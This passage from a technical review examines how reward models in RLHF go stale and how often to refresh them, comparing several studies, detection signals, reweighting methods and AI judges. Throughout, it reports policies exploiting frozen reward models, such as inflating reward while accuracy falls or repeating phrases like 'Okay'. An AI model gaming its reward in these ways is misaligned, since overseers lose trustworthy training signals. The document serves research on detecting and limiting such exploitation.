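At the other extreme, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step. It used GRPO to train policies of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward model received both the reference answer and the policy's response, and was 89% accurate on a benchmark of mathematical answers.

Despite that accuracy, the policy exploited the reward model when the reward model was frozen. Around step 120, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. Because the reward rose as performance fell, this was exploitation rather than an optimisation failure of the kind policy lag can cause. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving.

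| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | GSM8K | MATH500 | Math Odyssey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 74.1 | 54.6 | 39.3 |
| Frozen reward model | 30.8 | 29.7 | 11.9 |
| Automatic answer checker | 76.4 | 57.6 | 42.8 |
| Updated reward model | 77.0 | 58.1 | 44.2 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved. The paper reports an average of 38.9% across five tests for the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%, so the damage may have been greater than the reported average suggests.

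These updates used only automatically generated labels. For each problem, a program that compares final answers picked a correct response from the policy, and a language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer. The two versions formed a preference pair. The program is well suited to this because 96% of the answers it marks correct are correct, although it misses 37% of correct answers.

We can learn little about human labels from this set-up. Judgements arrived without delay, and training directly on the checker's verdicts worked almost as well as the full method, averaging 57.5% against 58.0%. Hong and colleagues also did not test a reward model updated just as often on pairs from an old policy, which would have shown whether freshness mattered.

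It is also unclear why the updates worked, because the rejected response in each pair was always an altered copy of a correct one, and the policy's own reward-exploiting responses never appeared as rejected examples. Frequent updates may have kept the reward model's scores tied to the final answer. Its errors may also have changed too quickly for the policy to learn to exploit any of them.

### A refit that changed the exploits

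The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a study of mental health counselling at the company Sword Health. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They also trained a story-writing policy against a different reward model fitted to human preferences. In both tasks the reward-model score kept rising, while the score on an external benchmark rose and then fell.

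The policies' repetitive wording was easy to see. Almost none of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay" before training, but about 60% did by the end. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An occasional "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most replies open the same way.

Repetition also explains much of the measured decline. The counselling benchmark averages five ratings, and the one for formulaic and repetitive writing accounted for half of the overall fall between the best checkpoint and the end of training. The other four each fell by less.

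Baldo and colleagues then refitted the reward model to correct these faults. They had a list of 20 habits from an earlier run and many responses that showed them. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred response had none of the listed habits and the rejected one had at least one. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward-model score climbed. The habits behind the second decline were mostly different from the first set.

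The old reward model was 78.48% accurate on the usual test set, and the new one was 78.61% accurate. That test could not detect the original faults or the ones that replaced them.

One remedy changes the reward during training without new preference labels. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and lists any habits the reward model appears to encourage. A second language model checks every response for the listed habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward-model score by half a point. Habits that no longer appear drop off the list.

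| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties helped in both tasks, and also with the refitted reward model. The scores still ended a little below their best, though some of that drop may be chance, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The first language model can add a habit to the list only after it has appeared in several responses, so the penalties always start after the exploitation has begun.

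### Why the results differ

The studies refreshed their reward models in very different ways:

| Study | Source of the new labels | Refresh schedule | Exploitation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | Every 6,000 PPO steps | Less each round, but never gone |
| Hong and colleagues | Answer checker and a language model | Every step | None visible |
| Baldo and colleagues | Language-model judge and the old reward model | Once | Returned, mostly with new habits |

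The most important difference is probably where the labels came from. Baldo and colleagues chose preferred responses from those the old reward model had scored in its top quarter, to make sure they were good. Any fault missing from the list of habits could therefore pass into the new labels, which may even have reinforced it. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to label every new pair independently of the proxy, so the new labels could correct errors that nobody had noticed. This makes the counselling experiment a better test of patching known faults than of a full label refresh.

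The studies also measured success differently. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so enough labels could in principle remove the whole gap. In the counselling study, the original reward model learned from psychologists' preferences, but a separate benchmark measured quality. If the benchmark's criteria for a good reply differ from the psychologists', part of the decline would remain even if the reward model predicted the psychologists' preferences perfectly.

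Mathematics is also an easier case than counselling, because a final answer is either right or wrong and every update can train the reward model on that same distinction. A counselling reply can be bad in so many ways that a list of 20 habits covers few of them.

The results agree more than they first appear to, because Baldo and colleagues refitted only once. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, exploitation also came back after one refresh and took several rounds to shrink. Ye and Benton's score-only reward model also needed repeated refreshes. A single refresh allows some more training, but continued training will need another.

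None of these studies collected new human labels, but their step counts show how demanding a human labeling schedule would be. In the first section's example, new labels took 20 hours and the policy updated once a minute. At that rate, the 120 steps before Hong and colleagues' policy began to fail would take two hours.

### Does a refreshed reward model work for a new policy?

A reward model refined alongside one policy may be accurate only for the responses that policy wrote. This becomes a problem if the developer restarts training or uses the reward model for a different language model.

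McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with a simulated running robot. They trained a policy and a reward model together, refreshing the labels throughout. A synthetic judge produced the labels from the true reward. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights.

Each run had 50 rounds of labelling and 2,000 comparisons in total. The runs differed in the amount of training between rounds, from about 20,000 steps in the shortest to about 160,000 in the longest. More training improved the original policy but made the reward model worse at training new policies. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the refresh interval while holding the number of labels constant, although the total amount of training also changed.

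McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels had become too concentrated on good behaviour. With long intervals, the original policy was already running well in most of the labelled clips, so the reward model learned little about how a policy starting from scratch should improve. In a simple grid world, however, longer intervals did not noticeably harm new policies.

Old labels are worth keeping after a refresh because a policy that restarts from the original model will again write the kind of responses it wrote early on, and the reward model needs to score those correctly too. This and the larger number of labels may both help explain why pooling all rounds worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

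Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had better results with new policies. Their method starts with a hand-written reward function and learns a correction to it from preference labels. The correction stays close to zero wherever the original function agrees with the labels. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, the corrected rewards trained new policies to nearly the best possible performance. The hand-written function probably helped by giving sensible scores to behaviour that the labels didn't cover, which an ordinary RLHF reward model doesn't have as a fallback.

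They also trained the new policies for longer than the original ones. The traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. A reward function that has worked for one length of training may therefore still fail with more, and the researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as the original ones. These tests used simulated labels and only three random seeds.

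### Signs that a refresh is due

None of these studies tested a rule for deciding when to refresh, but their results suggest several signals a developer could watch, each of which can miss some problems.

**Accuracy on new pairs.** Accuracy on the original test set is no use here, as the counselling study showed. A better check is to have people label a few hundred pairs from the current policy and see how often the reward model predicts their choices. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is

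$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the decline from 74% to 67% that Bai and colleagues saw between early and online policies.

Accuracy can also fall because the responses have become more alike in quality. The reward model's confidence helps distinguish this from staleness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each pair of scores implies a probability that the higher-scoring response wins, and the average of these probabilities is the accuracy the reward model should achieve. If measured accuracy is 67%, an average of 68% means the pairs are close in quality, while an average of 80% means the reward model is overconfident about the policy's new responses and needs a refit.

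If nearly every response from the current policy has a habit that the reward model overrates, the habit won't affect the reward model's accuracy on pairs of those responses, because both have it. Comparing new responses with those from the last labelled policy reveals the habit. If the reward model's scores imply that the new responses should win 73% of these comparisons, but people prefer them in only 55%, the policy has improved much less than the scores indicate.

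This is the most direct signal, but it is slow with human judges. If each comparison takes two minutes, 20 annotators could finish 400 in 40 minutes, but the queue and quality checks in the earlier example of label latency would add two days. A language model or a second reward model can judge immediately, although it may share the first reward model's errors.

**Distance since the last refresh.** The developer can calculate this at any time without a judge. It requires a saved copy of the policy whose responses people labelled, $\pi_{\text{label}}$, and a sample of $n$ responses from the current policy:

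$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{label}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Distance can miss a narrow exploit. If 1% of replies begin with "Okay" at first and 60% do later, that change alone requires a KL distance of only

$$0.6 \log\frac{0.60}{0.01} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.40}{0.99} \approx 2.1 \text{ nats}$$

This is far below the 200 nats at which Wolf and colleagues' first reward model failed. Teams therefore have to base a distance limit on earlier rounds of the same project, and crossing it is best treated as a reason to look more closely.

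**The spread of scores.** Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores. They rescaled each set to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

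Here $a$ and $a'$ are two proxy scores, $b$ and $b'$ are two gold scores, and $k$ is a similarity measure that is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. The result is zero if the two distributions match. In the simulation, the discrepancy fell as the policy approached the labelled responses and rose again at large KL distances. It rose in every round, most quickly in the first.

The measure needs gold scores for the same responses, and people normally provide comparisons instead of scores. It also ignores which response received which score. If the proxy gives three responses 1, 2 and 3 while the gold model gives them 3, 2 and 1, the two score distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite. The measure is therefore more useful for research than for deciding when to refresh.

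Some warning signs are easy to track during training. In Hong and colleagues' frozen run, the training reward rose sharply towards its maximum as accuracy fell. Counting common openings and repeated phrases would have revealed "Okay" and "galactic" long before they appeared in most responses. Neither sign proves exploitation, since rewards also rise when a policy improves.

A developer could combine these signals by checking distance and repetition automatically and pausing training for human comparisons when either passes a limit. The developer could then use the results to tighten or relax the limit for the next round. For example, if the new responses win far fewer comparisons than predicted at 30 nats, the next limit might be 15. Pausing matters because the judgements take two days to arrive, and a policy that kept training during that time could suffer a lasting loss of variety in its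 responses.

### Refresh interval and policy lag together

A limited search found no experiment that varies the refresh interval and the policy lag together, so it is unclear whether old responses make stale labels more harmful. Baldo and colleagues discarded responses more than eight steps old but never changed that limit. McKinney and colleagues changed the refresh interval but not the way their policy reused old experience.

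On a weekly schedule, a lag of eight updates should add almost nothing to the age of labels that are already thousands of updates old. The indirect effects could matter more. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, lag slowed PPO's progress, so labels might stay useful for more updates. But extra updates on each batch moved the policy further for the same gain, which would make the labels stale sooner.

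With live labelling, labels and responses could be delayed by similar amounts. If new labels arrive after nine updates and the generator is eight updates behind, the queued responses are almost as old as the labels used to train the reward model that scores them. Each reward model refit then also changes the rewards for responses already in the system. McKinney and colleagues dealt with this by rescoring all stored experience after every refit, so their policy still learned from old behaviour but always with the newest reward model's scores.

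## Can old labels be made to last longer?

A round of human labelling takes days, so researchers have looked for ways to keep training without one. They have reweighted the old labels, refitted the reward model on unlabelled responses, replaced the human labellers with a language model, and kept the policy close to responses people have already judged. All four methods save human time, but none can measure what people think of a response unlike any they have seen.

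### Reweighting the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, uses importance weights to change how much each preference label counts in training the reward model. A learner can use the same ratios to correct for policy lag.

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy whose responses people labelled, $y_w$ the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. Fitting a reward model normally means minimising the average of this loss over the labelled pairs:

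$$\ell = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. Ideally, the average would be over pairs from the current policy, $\pi$. The probability that $\pi$ writes a given pair is $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, so multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

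The judges' preferences cancel out of $w$ because their choice depends on the two responses, not on which policy wrote them. The developer needs the old policy's probability for every labelled response, but no new responses or labels. This requirement rules out many public datasets, and a team that pools labels from several checkpoints would have to keep every checkpoint.

Suppose readers prefer longer summaries up to 200 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Most of the old labels compare short summaries, so the reward model learns to reward length. If the policy now writes 300-word summaries, the weights increase the influence of the few labelled pairs of long summaries, and the reward model learns to penalize length instead. A reward model that could learn both preferences would not need the weights, given enough labels.

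Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with a very small reward model. Three rounds of weighted fitting brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early.

### Where there is nothing to reweight

Weighting breaks down when the old policy almost never wrote what the current policy writes. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B:

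| Response | Old policy | Current policy | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 99.9% | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |

Only a pair with one A and one B shows which response people prefer. The current policy would produce such a pair half the time, but the old policy produced one only 0.2% of the time. A thousand labelled pairs from the old policy therefore contain about two useful comparisons on average, with a 14% chance of containing none.

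Each useful comparison gets a weight of about 250, but there are still only two of them. If judges mislabel a quarter of comparisons, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two labels is wrong, and the weight multiplies the effect of any mistake. In this example the weights can't change the estimate of how much better B is, because every useful pair has the same weight.

A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the formula remains valid in theory, but a real dataset is finite. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. A largest weight of 10 therefore requires about 100 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

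### How much did the weights contribute?

For the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy. The researchers refitted the proxy after every 100,000 responses generated in training. They also moved the anchor of the KL penalty, so that it measured distance from the latest checkpoint instead of the original policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

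| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Only the first row is an average over several random seeds. The method adds little time to a run. Two refits lengthened one from 549 to 653 minutes, and most of the increase came from training the reward models.

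The weights probably contributed little to these gains. To reduce noise, the researchers used a version of the weights that can't exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. Since $10^{0.001}$ is about 1.002, no pair could count more than about 0.2% above normal, and a pair that had become a million times less likely still counted almost 99% as much. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend.

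A test on one seed suggests that most of the gain came from moving the anchor instead. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the anchor while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. The test did not include a refit with equal weights, so the remaining gain could come from the small weights or from switching to a newly fitted reward model with slightly different errors.

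They also tested an existing method that weights each DPO pair by its probability under the current policy, without dividing by its probability under the old one. The correction is exact only if the old policy assigned every response the same probability. The method beat plain DPO in three of the six settings and did worse in the other three.

### Refitting on unlabelled responses

A current policy can generate thousands of responses in minutes, and these are examples of what the reward model will have to score next. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use them to refit the reward model in two ways. Both methods start with an ordinary round of RLHF. After the refit, both go back to the original model and train a new policy from it against the refitted reward model.

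Their more successful method makes its own preference labels:

1. The trained policy writes ten responses to a prompt.
2. A second language model groups the responses that mean the same thing.
3. If the largest group has at least five responses, the one with the highest reward-model score becomes the preferred response. A random response from another group becomes the rejected one.
4. The researchers refit the reward model on these pairs together with the original human labels.

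The other method uses the existing labels without adding new ones. It trains the reward model to fit them while its internal representation keeps only what two responses to the same prompt have in common. This should remove superficial detail, but preference labels are also based on the differences between those responses.

With human labels and human evaluation, the first method beat a reference model in 57.4% of comparisons, the second in 56.5%, and ordinary PPO in 55.1%. The test had 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The human results alone therefore don't establish that either method helps. With a simulated judge, the first method scored three to five points higher than PPO on all three benchmarks.

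The generated labels are weak. They agreed with the simulated judge 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model ranked two responses. Even if the errors were random, it would take about six labels of 59% accuracy to match one of 70%, and some of the errors are systematic. Lang and colleagues found that the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the new labels may strengthen a bias towards length.

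The method also treats the policy's most common answer as the best one. If training has taught the policy to give the same invented fact in seven responses out of ten, the refit will reward that fact. Open-ended prompts often have no common answer, so the method adds least when the best answer depends on people's tastes. For example, it discarded a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad but kept a request for synonyms of "tenacious".

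Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the label-generating method because they found no public code. It did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On summaries with the smallest policy, it averaged 57.1%, against 62.9% for PPO, and varied widely between seeds. This is weak evidence against the original method, because they were testing a competitor to their own method and their version used a different model for grouping responses and a lower threshold.

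*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model both the text and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next token. After each policy update, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair. To save time, it retrains only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states. The researchers report that adding R2M to RLOO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%, and on Reddit summaries by 6.3%.

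The reward model chooses the winner in each of these pairs, so its mistakes become training labels. The loss for a pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap between the two responses, and it always falls as the gap grows. Training on a wrongly ranked pair therefore pushes the scores further in the wrong direction. A second term in R2M's loss also widens the differences within each group. The hidden states may still help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but they contain no new information about what people want.

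### An AI judge in place of people

A language model can judge a pair of responses in seconds, so Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one during training in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two responses, a large version picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice. The judge compared each pair in both orders because language models can favour whichever response comes first.

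This removes almost all of the label latency. At 128 pairs per step, 12,000 steps require about 1.5 million judgements, which would take the 20 annotators in the earlier example more than 500 days.

The researchers compared this online version of DPO with ordinary DPO on human labels collected in advance. Human raters gave these verdicts:

| Task | Online version better | Tie | Offline version better |
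|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Fresh labels are only one possible reason for this result. The online version also learned from the policy's own responses and from a different judge. In a four-way comparison on summaries, raters chose the online version 58% of the time, standard RLHF 6%, and a version of RLHF with AI labels 3%. Both RLHF versions train on current responses but score them with a fitted reward model, so they share the weakness that Guo and colleagues set out to remove. They also use a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

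An AI judge is also easy to correct once someone has noticed a fault. Telling the judge to prefer shorter responses reduced the policy's average response length from about 120 tokens to about 40 without any relabeling, and quality stayed above the starting model's. But an unintended preference in the judge could change the policy just as strongly.

The researchers tracked progress with a different model, Gemini Pro, to reduce the risk of rewarding such a preference in evaluation. Judged by Gemini Pro, the online policy was still improving late in training, while offline DPO declined sharply after about 3,500 steps. Human raters saw only the best checkpoint of each method, so their ratings can't show whether the online policy would eventually exploit its judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* did find such exploitation when the judge was a language model that writes out its verdicts.

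Later work has varied the judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) has the judge give scores instead of choosing between two responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model as the annotator and found that it had difficulty distinguishing between the policy's new responses, which were very different from both the preferred and rejected responses in the original dataset. Labelling new responses immediately helps little if the judge is as unreliable on them as a stale reward model.

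In *CroCo* (2026), online training did worse than offline training with the same scorer. The policy was EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and a fixed reward model ranked its responses. On Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model. That is plausible, but the score could also have stayed flat because the policy failed to learn for some other reason. The scorer was a conventional reward model, so the result applies to AI judges only by analogy.

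### Having people check the judge

A compromise is to have the AI judge label everything and people check a sample. Ye and Benton's experiments with a simulated expert, described earlier, come close to this. In the research-plan task, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy and the everyday judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. Haiku received the expert's written comments but not its private reasoning. A limited search found no such test with human auditors.

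The choice of which responses to check strongly affects how many exploits the developer finds. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses contain an exploit, and all 200 score in the top tenth. A random sample of 400 from all the responses would contain about eight of them, while a random sample of 400 from the top tenth would contain about 80. The developer still needs some responses chosen at random from the full set, because it can't estimate the policy's average quality from the top tenth alone.

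Auditing still involves a human delay, because people need days to find the judge's mistakes. On the weekly schedule in the earlier example, a fault that appears just after one sample can go uncorrected for 13 days, and the AI judge will reward it at every step until then.

### Holding the policy back

The last option is to keep the policy within the region where the reward model is still reliable. A KL penalty does this by setting a limit on how far the policy will eventually move. With penalty $\beta$, the best policy reweights the anchor policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in Zhao and colleagues' theorem. If the anchor policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, this shifts the whole distribution upwards by $s^2/\beta$, and the distance is

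$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With $s = 1$, the policy ends up here:

| Penalty $\beta$ | KL distance (nats) | Rise in average reward-model score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Doubling the penalty cuts the KL distance to a quarter and halves the rise in score. Once the policy reaches the limit set by the penalty, it stays there however long the judges take, so labels on its responses are still fresh when they arrive. The penalty in effect pauses training without anyone choosing when. The policy stops learning, and any further updates waste computing time.

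Doubling the penalty to get this safety margin can slow progress only modestly. On Gao and colleagues' curve, half the best distance still brings 85% of the gain, so a developer would need about five label rounds for the progress that four would otherwise bring. But the penalty gives little protection against narrow exploits such as the counsellor's "Okay".

The choice of anchor matters as much as the size of the penalty. To limit label staleness, the penalty should measure distance from the policy whose responses people labelled, and the anchor should move when new labels arrive. Moving it without new labels has the opposite effect. If the policy trains to its limit against the same reward model $m$ times, with the anchor moved to the latest policy each time, the factors multiply:

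$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{label}}(y \mid x)\, e^{m\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single run with a penalty of $\beta/m$ would produce the same policy. Under the normal distribution above, three such stages allow nine times as much KL distance from the labelled responses as one stage.

That helps explain why moving the anchor worked in Ackermann and colleagues' test. The original penalty probably stopped the policy from changing further while the first reward model was still useful, and moving the anchor let it continue. Weakening a fixed penalty also improved ordinary PPO, but not to the level of the full method. Developers may get more out of their existing labels by loosening a tight penalty, provided they check the policy against independent judgements as it changes. In a longer run of the full method, the win rate rose from 71.7% with two refits to 74.4% with three and 74.9% with four,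 so by the fourth, refitting on the old labels was adding little.
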